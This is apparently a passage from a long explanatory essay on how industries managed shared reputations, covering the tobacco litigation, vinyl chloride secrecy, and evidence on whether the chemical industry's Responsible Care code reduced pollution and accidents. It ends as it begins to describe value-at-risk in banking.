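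In 1994 a former paralegal leaked thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson documents that he had copied while working for one of the company's law firms. The documents reached Congress, newspapers and a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. State governments were beginning to sue the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers, and their lawyers could now compare the companies' public statements with their private papers.

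Liggett, one of the smaller manufacturers, broke with the other companies in 1997. It admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, restricted its advertising, added disclosures to its packs and cooperated with the state and federal cases against its competitors. It sold mainly discount cigarettes and did little traditional consumer advertising, so it probably had less to lose than Philip Morris if the image of smoking suffered. The 1953 agreement had worked because any company that broke it would be worse off. After the leaks revealed part of the secret that the agreement protected, a small company could gain more by settling with the states than by helping larger rivals keep it.

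In 1998 the major companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states and the District of Columbia. The agreement closed the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had written and taught the companies' common text. Not every company gave up that text. At the federal trial that began in 2004, Lorillard's general counsel testified that the company still did not regard secondhand smoke as a proven health hazard.

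The international network also outlived the American bodies. INFOTAB's successor, the Tobacco Documentation Centre, was still sending arguments to its members in 2008. More recently, tobacco companies have worked through general business groups. *Big Tobacco promotes e-cigarettes, undermines health protections through U.S. business groups worldwide*, an article by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, describes research documenting the influence of American Chambers of Commerce on tobacco policy in more than 60 countries over 15 years.

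### What the courts decided

Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had run a racketeering enterprise and defrauded smokers. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive and that secondhand smoke is harmful. They had also falsely denied controlling nicotine levels to sustain addiction and marketing to young people. She also found that they had misrepresented light cigarettes and suppressed research and documents.

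In the *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that the government had not met the requirements of the racketeering law. In 2009, the D.C. Circuit rejected nearly all the legal objections they raised on appeal.

| The companies' argument | The appeals court's answer |
|---|---|
| A group of corporations cannot be a racketeering "enterprise" | It can, as every federal appeals court to consider the question had held |
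| The judge pieced together intent from what different employees knew | The court doubted that method, but found enough evidence that senior executives knew their statements were false |
| Free speech protects their public statements | It does not protect deliberate falsehoods |
| The law protects competitors who lobby together | The protection does not cover deliberately false statements, and the fraud was aimed at consumers |
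| The Federal Trade Commission had approved "light" and "low tar" labels | It had not, and the fraud went beyond the labels |
| The 1998 settlement already prevented further fraud | The companies began to evade it almost immediately |

The court sent four issues about the remedies back to Kessler. It also ordered her to dismiss the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute from the case, because by then they existed only to wind up their affairs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

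The government asked the court to make the companies surrender their profits from the fraud, but the D.C. Circuit ruled during the trial that the racketeering law did not allow this in a civil case. Kessler instead banned misleading descriptions such as "light", forbade the companies to re-create their joint bodies and ordered them to publish corrections. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the corrections appeared in newspapers and on television only in 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the Frank Statement.

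### Did other industries copy tobacco?

Many researchers think that other industries have behaved similarly. In *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (*New England Journal of Medicine*), Chartres, Apollonio, Bero and colleagues (2026) report that the tobacco, drug, opioid, fossil fuel, food and chemical industries all influence science, capture regulators and shape public opinion. They draw on an archive of more than 24 million documents from the six industries. Wittenberg (2026), in a news report on the article, *Paper tells how industries ‘shape the narrative’ on health threats*, describes the industries as following a playbook that the tobacco industry created. That is a stronger claim, since industries can use the same methods without learning them from each other.

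In *The Corporate Playbook*, a paper for a free-market think tank, Snowdon (2025) doubts that the methods are distinctive. Studies of this kind typically list lobbying, building alliances, proposing voluntary codes, suing, criticising opponents and offering officials gifts or jobs. Snowdon points to a review of 35 such studies, none of which compared its industry with a harmless one, and adds that public health campaigners use most of the same tactics. However, he accepts that the tobacco companies' coordinated denial was distinctive, and that the makers of asbestos and thalidomide also disputed evidence and delayed action.

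Snowdon is right that a list of lobbying tactics cannot identify a dishonest industry. Chartres and colleagues describe how a group formed by the tobacco industry successfully opposed a stricter limit on phosphine, a gas that kills insects in stored tobacco. The group said the proposal was not based on "sound science" and hired a former official to write an article playing down the danger. These tactics would look the same to an outsider whether or not the group believed its argument.

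His objection is much weaker where internal papers contradict public statements. In 1980 DuPont and 3M learned that two of eight employees who had worked at DuPont while pregnant had given birth to children with eye or facial defects. DuPont told its staff there was no known evidence that exposure to the chemical C8 had reached harmful levels. We can tell that this was misleading without a control group. DuPont's conduct resembles that of tobacco executives, but it does not show a whole industry agreeing on a common text.

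Researchers also cannot tell from the archive how common such conduct is. Most of its documents came from lawsuits, whistleblowers and official disclosures, so it mainly covers industries that somebody already suspected.

The sugar industry's history complicates the idea that other industries copied tobacco. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a 2015 study, American sugar companies set up the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943 to fund research that supported their position. The tobacco companies formed their own research committee 11 years later and hired Robert Hockett, the foundation's first scientific director, as the committee's associate scientific director. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a 2025 history, argues that the sugar industry invented many of the methods later credited to tobacco. Hockett's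 move does not prove this, but it shows one way the methods could have passed from sugar to tobacco.

Tobacco companies passed some of their methods to the food industry, mainly by buying food companies. After Philip Morris bought General Foods in 1985, it put tobacco executives in charge and applied what it knew about developing and marketing cigarettes. One result was 36 child-tested flavours of Kool-Aid.

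## How did the chemical industry move from shared secrecy to a shared safety code?

In the early 1970s, American chemical companies used their trade association, the Manufacturing Chemists' Association (now the American Chemistry Council), to keep cancer findings confidential. By 1990 the same association required every member to adopt a public safety programme called Responsible Care.

### Vinyl chloride

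Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC, the plastic in pipes, cable insulation and flooring. Soffritti, Sass and colleagues report in *Vinyl chloride* that the association set a limit of 500 parts per million for factory air in 1954. Five years later, a Dow toxicologist told B.F. Goodrich, a PVC maker, that this level would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. Dow's scientists published their animal study in 1961 and recommended 50 parts per million, but the limit did not change.

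In 1964 John Creech, a doctor who examined Goodrich's employees, found four workers with a rare disease that destroys bone in the fingertips. The association paid the University of Michigan to study it. In 1969 the researchers recommended enough ventilation to keep the gas below 50 parts per million, and the association's occupational health committee voted seven to three to reject the report as written. It accepted a version that called the cause of the disease unknown and treated 50 parts per million only as a sign of adequate ventilation. The final text did not show that three members had been willing to accept the original.

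The evidence that vinyl chloride causes cancer came from Italy. In 1970 P. L. Viola reported tumours in rats that had breathed it at 30,000 parts per million. Cesare Maltoni in Bologna then tested much lower concentrations, partly with money from European producers, including Britain's ICI. In 1972 Dow and other American manufacturers agreed in writing to keep his results secret until the Europeans released them. The two groups met on 14 November at the Manufacturing Chemists' Association's headquarters in Washington. ICI's representative refused to discuss the European work until the tables were cleared of paper, so that nobody could take notes. The Americans then learned that animals had developed liver and kidney cancers at 250 parts per million, half the level allowed in factories.

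The companies took the results seriously. An Ethyl Corporation memo of February 1973, quoted in PBS's *The Program*, recorded that everyone agreed the gas caused cancer at or above about 250 parts per million. A Dow memo the next month called for new data "to refute, or to explain the European data". *The Program* is a collection of extracts that the makers of a television documentary chose from internal papers, so it probably leans towards the most damaging ones.

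Some producers worried more about hairspray, which used vinyl chloride as a propellant, than about factories. Goodrich had calculated in 1969 that hairdressers in small rooms might breathe as much of the gas as its own plant workers. A Union Carbide employee noted in 1973 that compensation laws limited what a company owed its workers, while a company selling the gas for aerosols had "essentially unlimited liability to the entire U.S. population". At an association meeting that January, members discussed leaving the aerosol market, but they also worried that discouraging the use of vinyl chloride in aerosols too strongly would draw attention to the danger in their plants.

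### What the regulators heard

On 30 January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research agency for workplace hazards, publicly asked for information on vinyl chloride. A 26 March letter to a Conoco executive, held in the PBS collection, mentions a "moral obligation" not to withhold significant information from the government.

The association also wrote to member companies on 26 March, and this may be the same letter. In Union Carbide's *Manufacturing Chemists Association Vinyl Chloride Research Projects* (1973), a memo about a planning meeting in May, an employee wrote that the association's letter "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" if the information never reached the public or the government. The employee gave this as a reason to brief NIOSH.

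The planners disagreed about how much to tell the agency. The chairman, from Dow, pressed ICI's David Duffield hard for permission to use the interim European results. An association paper from the same days advised against volunteering any reference to the European project, though members could not deny knowing about it if asked. The planners also cut several items from the briefing:

- They removed a recommended limit of 50 parts per million, because they expected the government to reduce any proposed limit tenfold and believed that no resin plant could operate at 5.
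- They left out a small Dow study that had found eight cancers among exposed workers and 4.2 in the comparison group.
- They deleted all references to aerosols, at the insistence of Union Carbide and Allied Chemical.

Accounts of the briefing on 17 July 1973 conflict. *Vinyl Chloride Research Program* (Best, 1973), the association's confidential notes, records that when a NIOSH scientist asked, Duffield gave 250 parts per million as the lowest level at which tumours had appeared. Duffield also said there was so far no reason to suspect a threat to human health. The notes add that another NIOSH scientist had been puzzled by a caller who could no longer buy vinyl chloride for aerosols. Dow's representative replied that his company had stopped selling it for that purpose.

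NIOSH's director, M. M. Key, gave a Senate subcommittee a different account. In *NIOSH Testimony by M. M. Key, August 21, 1974* (Key, 1974), he said the agency heard about European studies that summer but not that they had produced liver cancers. Soffritti and colleagues go further, writing that the companies did not mention the finding at 250 parts per million at all. However, in a later NIOSH report, *Worker Exposure to Vinyl Chloride in Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride Production*, Jones (1977) accepts that the association had told the agency about tumours in animals. Best and Key could both be right, since Best did not record in his notes which organ the tumours were in.

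On 22 January 1974 Goodrich told NIOSH that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, the same cancer that Maltoni's animals had developed. Only 20 to 30 Americans a year develop this cancer, and Creech had found four deaths from it at the plant. The government lowered the exposure limit to 50 parts per million in April 1974 and to 1 part per million a year later, after a federal appeals court rejected the industry's challenge. The industry had predicted costs of up to $90 billion and the loss of two million jobs. Soffritti and colleagues cite a later analysis that put the actual cost at $278 million.

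### Did the companies conspire?

The papers came to light when Billy Baggett, a Louisiana lawyer, sued thirty companies and the association on behalf of the widow of a chemical worker who had died of angiosarcoma. He obtained hundreds of thousands of documents. The historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner used them in their 2002 book *Deceit and Denial*, which has a chapter titled "Evidence of an Illegal Conspiracy by Industry". Markowitz told PBS that the industry was determined to keep the story quiet for as long as possible.

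Philip Scranton, a business historian at Rutgers University, wrote a 41-page critique of Markowitz and Rosner's book as an expert witness for the chemical companies. According to The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History*, which sides with Markowitz and Rosner, he accused them of selective quotation and one-sided advocacy. He also objected to their writing about "industry" when, in his view, there were only individual companies. They answered that the companies had formed an association that claimed to speak for the industry. In History News Network's *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians*, they added that companies exploit historians' taste for complexity to obscure corporate responsibility. Both sides had a stake in the argument, since Markowitz was testifying for a worker with liver cancer who was suing the companies.

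Mary Graham made a stronger objection in "Reducing toxic risks", her 2003 review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. She argued that competitors had different interests and did not act together. Plastics manufacturers, for example, wanted more work on safety standards than their association would support, and eventually formed a new association.

The documents support a narrower charge than the chapter title suggests. The companies signed a secrecy agreement and for months together concealed what they knew was evidence of cancer at concentrations their workers could legally breathe. But the memo that gave the chapter its title offered a reason to inform the government, and the chairman from Dow was pushing for disclosure. Maltoni himself had presented early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, although regulators do not seem to have noticed. The companies eventually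 told NIOSH part of what they knew, but left out the lower limit that their own scientists had recommended.

### Bhopal and the six-kilometre line

In December 1984, twenty tons of methyl isocyanate, a lethal gas, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed at least 3,000 people and injured some 200,000, according to *Policing Pollution* (1994), a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council. King and Lenox report that between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, while the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. In a 1990 poll, only the tobacco industry rated lower. Bhopal does not explain the whole decline, because the industry also faced anger over accidents and toxic waste elsewhere.

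In the early 1980s, Dow's Canadian company measured public opinion at different distances from its plants. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that people within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself. People farther away judged Dow by their image of the whole industry, so there it shared a reputation commons with other chemical firms.

### A one-page statement in Canada

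In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a nonbinding, one-page statement of good intentions called Responsible Care. A dozen members signed it in 1983, after the contamination at Love Canal, a chemical waste site in New York State, became better understood. Others refused, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might enforce it against them after an accident. In 1984 a poll showed that the public widely distrusted the industry, and then a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. That year the association made commitment to the statement a condition of membership.

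The association wanted to prevent stricter regulation as well as accidents. Canada was reviewing its law on toxic substances, and the association's president warned that public mistrust could lead to "harsh and perhaps unmanageable restrictions". Like the tobacco companies with their advertising codes, the chemical makers regulated themselves to pre-empt government rules, but they let outsiders influence what the codes said. Task forces of company experts drafted six codes of practice with 152 elements. A panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed each code through an average of six or seven drafts.

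The central idea also came from outside the industry, from a group the federal government had convened to improve the law. The group had recommended controlling chemicals "from cradle to grave", and the association adopted the phrase as the plan for its codes. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions of Responsible Care, though many did not require members to take part.

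### What the American code required

King and Lenox date the creation of the American programme to October 1989, though some accounts give 1988. Nash also gives 1989 as the year the board decided to make adoption a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution prevention, the safety of chemical processes, employees' health, distribution, and product stewardship, which means looking after a product once it has left the plant.

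The codes listed what companies had to do but set no emissions targets. The pollution prevention code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each company decided how much to reduce and how. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Comparing the code with the way the companies had handled vinyl chloride shows how far the risk framing had moved.

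| Part of the framing | Vinyl chloride, early 1970s | Responsible Care, 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Gas that harms workers inside the plant | Accidents, waste and misuse, from the laboratory to disposal |
| Measure | The concentration of gas in factory air | The number of management practices a company has adopted |
| Standard of proof | Illness in people, with animal tumours treated as a reason for more research | The company's own yearly assessment, signed by its chief executive |
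| Responsibility | Each producer, up to its factory fence | Producers, together with their suppliers, distributors and customers |

The clearest change was in whom producers were responsible for. In 1973 the planners justified leaving aerosols out of the NIOSH briefing by saying that aerosols endangered no workers except "beauticians and can fillers". The product stewardship code made those workers the producers' concern. Some companies acted on the change. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 medium-sized firms, all of which had begun to audit the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals. A few had dropped distributors that fell short.

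The change from measuring gas concentrations to listing adopted practices was less of an improvement. An inspector can check a gas concentration, which can show that a plant is dangerous. A list of adopted practices describes how a company is organised, so a firm could report steady progress while its pollution stayed the same. King and Lenox compared members with similar firms outside the programme and found that members cut their toxic releases no faster. The code also did not settle how much evidence of harm should oblige a company to act, a question that had divided the vinyl chloride makers.

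### From self-assessment to outside certification

At first the American association set no deadline for adopting the code, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how each company had graded itself. In 1996 the board told members to adopt every practice by the end of 1999, and it began giving the names of lagging firms to one of its committees. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it had expelled nobody, though some firms reportedly resigned under pressure.

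Even so, the chemical industry went further than most. The few other American trade associations with environmental codes mostly belonged to industries with troubles of their own. The American Petroleum Institute launched its code in 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Forestry companies followed in 1994, when most of the public doubted that they managed forests sustainably.

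The strictest code came from the chemical distributors. Manufacturers had begun inspecting distributors under Responsible Care, each in its own way. The distributors' association created a common code in 1991, and in 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by an outside firm. It ended the membership of nine companies that refused. Distributors had a stronger reason to comply than manufacturers did, because they could lose their suppliers if they didn't.

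The Canadian association introduced outside verification in 1994. The American association offered it as an option the same year, and about half its members had been verified by July 2000. A consultant hired by the association assembled each team from chemical industry managers and outsiders, including at least one person from the local community. Teams checked, for instance, that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it.

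Customers also pressed for stricter checks. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would have to be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association argued that Responsible Care was at least equivalent, but Ford was sceptical and wanted an independent auditor. In the mid-2000s the association began requiring its members to be certified by outside auditors. The auditors certify a company's management system, so its pollution limits still come from the law and the company itself.

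## Did the chemical industry's code make plants safer?

Unlike in many industries, outsiders can use government records to test whether the chemical industry's safety code worked. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected yearly reports on how much of each listed toxic chemical a factory releases, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, keeps files on serious accidents. Both sets of records cover members of the chemical association and firms that never joined, so economists can compare the two groups. Their results are discouraging for Responsible Care on pollution, and better but less reliable on accidents.

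### How members' pollution compared

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but members were large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

Comparing raw weights would have been misleading, because the government's list included both phosgene, a war gas, and methanol. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the smallest accidental spill that requires emergency action under federal law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, and the weight is one divided by the threshold. A plant's toxicity-weighted emissions are then

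E = Σ w<sub>c</sub>e<sub>c</sub>,

where e<sub>c</sub> is the number of pounds of chemical c that the plant released and w<sub>c</sub> is the chemical's weight. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 20,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 + 4 = 14.

Big plants release more than small ones, and some chemicals are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated the expected score for a plant with a given number of employees in each branch of the industry in each year. A plant's relative emissions are its actual score minus the expected one, divided by the usual variation among plants in its branch. If the expected score for the plant above is 10 and the usual variation is 4, its relative emissions are +1. A firm's figure is the average for its plants, weighted toward larger ones.

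In 1990, firms were more likely to be members of the association if they had high relative emissions, operated in dirtier branches of the industry, were larger, or had names that business students recognised. Most of these firms had probably joined before the association had a code, so this pattern is weak evidence that the code caused adverse selection. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990, or that clean ones left.

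Members' relative emissions then improved more slowly than those of other firms. The gap was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, which in effect compares a firm with its own past. That test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it was unlikely to detect much. On a simpler measure, the yearly percentage change in a firm's total weighted emissions, the gap remained significant under the same control. After 1990, other firms' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than two.

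King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier in 1990 partly because they reported their releases more carefully. The industry's total weighted emissions also fell by nearly half over the period, so slower improvement did not mean that emissions were rising.

### Correcting for who joins

Firms choose whether to join, so a simple comparison of members with non-members is hard to interpret. The programme would look useless if companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, or effective if they joined to get credit for cuts they were already making.

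To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for instruments, meaning factors that affect whether a plant's owner joins but have no other effect on that plant's pollution. Suppose officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the promised work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member plant too, although nobody in Louisiana has pressed Dow to clean up. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, so they ran statistical tests for that kind of problem.

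They also distrusted some of the earlier data. King and Lenox had estimated the past size of plants partly from production ratios the plants filed with the government. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

An early version of their study, covering 2,735 plants, found no reduction in pollution per worker and, under some assumptions, a 7 to 9% increase in air pollution. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so that increase would offset roughly four years of the decline. One possible explanation is moral hazard, in that membership may have eased the pressure on firms to clean up.

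Neither version of the study found that the programme reduced pollution, but the size of the harm is uncertain. In the early version, members' air pollution per worker fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6% for other firms. The finding of harm therefore depends on correcting for differences between firms that joined and firms that did not.

### Did accidents become rarer?

After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a national commission recommended that drilling companies regulate themselves on the model of Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that nobody at that time had shown that any such programme reduced accidents. They matched OSHA's files to 2,963 plants for 1988 to 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

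Member plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. But members tended to be larger and to work in dirtier branches of the industry. After correcting for these differences and for self-selection into the programme, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme and 1.32 with it, a fall of 69%.

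There are good reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. The estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and it implies that without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as other plants had. The researchers also looked only at accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of safety rules related to the code, and estimated that without the programme members would have had 6.70 of these per 100 plants a year. These accidents are a subset of the 304, so they cannot be more common than all accidents together, and at least one of the estimates must be far off. When the researchers instead matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

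Their instrument is also open to dispute. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that counts as hazardous air pollutants, which federal law requires plants to control strictly. They reasoned that a firm already required to cut these pollutants gives up little by joining and promising to cut them. Equipment that cleans exhaust air should do little to prevent an explosion. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used the same ratio but expected it to discourage firms from joining, because firms already paying for the required equipment would not want further costs.

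Still, the programme could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. A chief executive who has to sign a yearly safety report, and answer for it to other chief executives at regional meetings, has reason to care about safety. Workers have their own reasons to cooperate, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting routine emissions, however, usually requires new equipment, and when no law limits a chemical, releasing less of it may earn a company nothing.

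The benefit may have faded. Li and colleagues fitted a similar model to data for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant fall in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme worked mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. OSHA's 1992 rule on the safety of chemical processes applied to firms whether or not they were members. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002.

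### What outside auditors changed

King and Lenox had concluded that a code like this one probably needs penalties imposed by outsiders who know how each firm performs. The association met part of this need in 2005, when it made outside certification compulsory.

Two studies tested the change to third-party certification by comparing members with other firms before and after it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

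The result for emissions is unsurprising, since the auditors checked management systems and set no limits on pollution. The result for accidents is weaker evidence, because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version of the accident study covered 150 accidents in 16 years, only about 55 of them at member plants. With so few, certification could have prevented a fair number of accidents without the researchers detecting it.

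### Why the studies disagree

| What the researchers compared | Plants and years | Result for members |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Slower improvement, but not significant in every test |
| Toxic releases, corrected for who joined | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | 15.9% higher |
| Serious accidents, corrected for who joined | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | 69% lower, or less by another method |
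| Toxic releases after certification | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | No discernible effect |
| Serious accidents after certification | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | No significant effect |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, as it did with deaths in coal mines. Toxic releases are mostly routine, while explosions are rare and sudden, and a company can reduce one without reducing the other. The period matters too, since the code went far beyond the law in 1988 but only a little beyond it by 2002.

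All five comparisons may also understate what the programme did for the whole industry, because non-members may have benefited too. The code called on members to audit their suppliers and customers, which could include chemical firms outside the association, and to train them where necessary. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have done more for non-members than for members, by drawing public attention to firms that had not joined. But the government had begun collecting every plant's emissions figures only a few years earlier, and that could also explain why non-members improved faster after 1990.

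### What investors believed

Members' emissions improved no faster than other firms', but investors became calmer about chemical accidents. Barnett and King searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks between 1980 and 2000. They left out Bhopal, accidents that hurt nobody and accidents that coincided with other company news. They then measured how each of the remaining 92 accidents affected the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations.

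Share prices move for many reasons, so they first estimated how each firm's shares usually moved with the stock market:

R<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>i</sub>R<sub>mt</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>,

where R<sub>it</sub> is the return on firm i's shares on day t and R<sub>mt</sub> is the return on the whole market. The abnormal return is the part that this relationship does not predict, R<sub>it</sub> − (α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>i</sub>R<sub>mt</sub>). If a share usually rises 1.2% on a day when the market rises 1%, and after an accident it rises only 0.2%, its abnormal return is −1%. Barnett and King added up the abnormal returns for the five days after each accident.

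Companies that had accidents lost about 1% of their value on average. The losses of other firms with plants in the same branch changed over time.

| Period | Average loss to other firms in the branch |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and the code (1985–1989) | About 1.1% |
| After the code (1990–2000) | Almost nothing |

The pattern fits a reputation commons that Bhopal damaged and Responsible Care repaired. But only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal and 17% from the five years after it, so the rise and much of the fall probably depend on around twenty accidents. Barnett and King tested whether investors might simply have forgotten Bhopal, but adding the number of days since the disaster to their model explained almost nothing more.

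They also found that after 1989, accidents at member firms did less harm to rivals, but there was no clear improvement for accidents at other firms. This counts against the idea that the association calmed investors by lobbying against new laws, because successful lobbying should have protected the industry whichever company had the accident. When a rival had an accident, members' shares were no better protected than those of other firms.

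A share price reflects what investors expect an accident to cost companies, including through new laws, lawsuits and lost customers. It does not measure the chance that a plant will leak. The risk investors perceive could therefore fall without plants becoming any safer.

### Smoke screen or better information?

Plant tours and advertisements can calm people in the same way. Suppose an outsider thinks the industry's plants are equally likely to be careful, with a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, or careless, with a 10% chance. A single accident raises the outsider's estimate of the probability that the plants are careless from 50% to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 83%. If a tour or advertisement had already lowered that estimate to 2%, the same accident would raise it to only 9%. The calculation is the same for an honest tour of a careful plant and an advertisement for a careless one.

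Barnett and King favour the more generous explanation. Responsible Care required members to tell local officials about the dangers of their plants, and companies ran thousands of tours. After visiting an Exxon plant, a city manager no longer had the same fears, but still thought it "ludicrous" to expect industry to be safe all the time. The association improved its emergency centre, which connects firefighters with experts on the chemicals they face, and large companies helped small ones respond to accidents. People who understand a hazard tend to read less into each mishap, which is why a train crash may cause less public alarm than a small leak at a nuclear waste site. On this view, investors were right to react less to an accident at a member plant, because they learned less from it than before.

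The smoke screen that King and Lenox describe, which makes careful and careless firms look alike, would have the same effect on share prices. The pollution studies fit this account. So does *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, in which Li and Khanna (2018) found that members had fewer planned inspections than other firms, meaning inspections not triggered by a plant's current performance, and possibly more lenient ones. Members were about as likely as other firms to be inspected for any reason, so they did not escape scrutiny altogether. The association also spent millions on advertising to make the industry seem more human.

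When a rival had an accident, members' shares did not fall less than other firms', as they should have if investors took membership as proof of safety. This result does not fit the view that the code was simply a smoke screen.

The evidence that the programme was a smoke screen is stronger for pollution than for accidents. No study has found that it brought a lasting improvement in pollution, but it plausibly did reduce accidents in its early years, though estimates of the size of the reduction are poor. Barnett and King did not measure how much members told their neighbours, so they could not tell whether investors were responding to better information or better publicity. Testing this would require comparing members that opened their plants with members that only signed up.

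### The association's own figures

3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* reports that more than 150 companies took part in Responsible Care in 2023, and that certain emissions and recordable injuries and illnesses fell. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* tells readers "Don't just take our word for it" and offers the association's outside audits as evidence that the programme works.

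Emissions fell across the whole industry in the 1990s, so the falls among members cannot show what the programme achieved without figures for similar firms outside it. Outside researchers could make that comparison if they knew which firms had belonged in each year. Li and colleagues repeatedly called and emailed the association to ask for its membership records, but it refused, so they had to guess which firms had been members from 2002 to 2004.

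## How did competing banks come to measure risk in the same way?

The chemical makers agreed on a list of practices and let each company grade itself. In the 1990s the largest banks settled on a more exact method, a formula that expresses the risk of a bank's trading as one sum of money. Regulators then used the formula to set each bank's minimum capital, meaning the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Banks usually earn more for their shareholders with less capital, so the choice of formula affected their profits as well as their safety.

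### One number for a trading desk

Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares, and the daily return on them has a standard deviation of 1%. If returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, they fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below average on 1% of days. The one-day 99% value-at-risk is therefore

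2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million.

If each day's return is independent of the last, some gains and losses cancel out over a longer period, so the risk grows with the square root of time. The ten-day figure is $2.33 million × √10, or about $7.4 million.

The same calculation works for bonds, currencies and shares together, once the bank has estimated how their prices move relative to one another. A chief executive can therefore compare quite different trading desks and set a limit for each.

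However, the figure does not depend on how large the losses are on the worst 1% of days. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues point out in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001) that a value-at-risk of $1 million is compatible with a largest possible loss of $1.1 million or of $100 million. Value-at-risk can also miss a risk entirely. A loan with a 0.7% chance of losing $10 million has a 99% value-at-risk of zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. If two desks each hold one such loan, to unrelated borrowers, both report a value-at-risk of zero, but the two loans together have a value-at-risk of $10 million, because the chance of at least one default is about 1.4%.

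### From J.P. Morgan to the Basel Committee

Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of J.P. Morgan, wanted a short report every afternoon on how much the bank might lose by the next day. In 1993 he led a study of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an exchange rate. The study was for the Group of Thirty, a Washington think tank of bankers and officials led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve.

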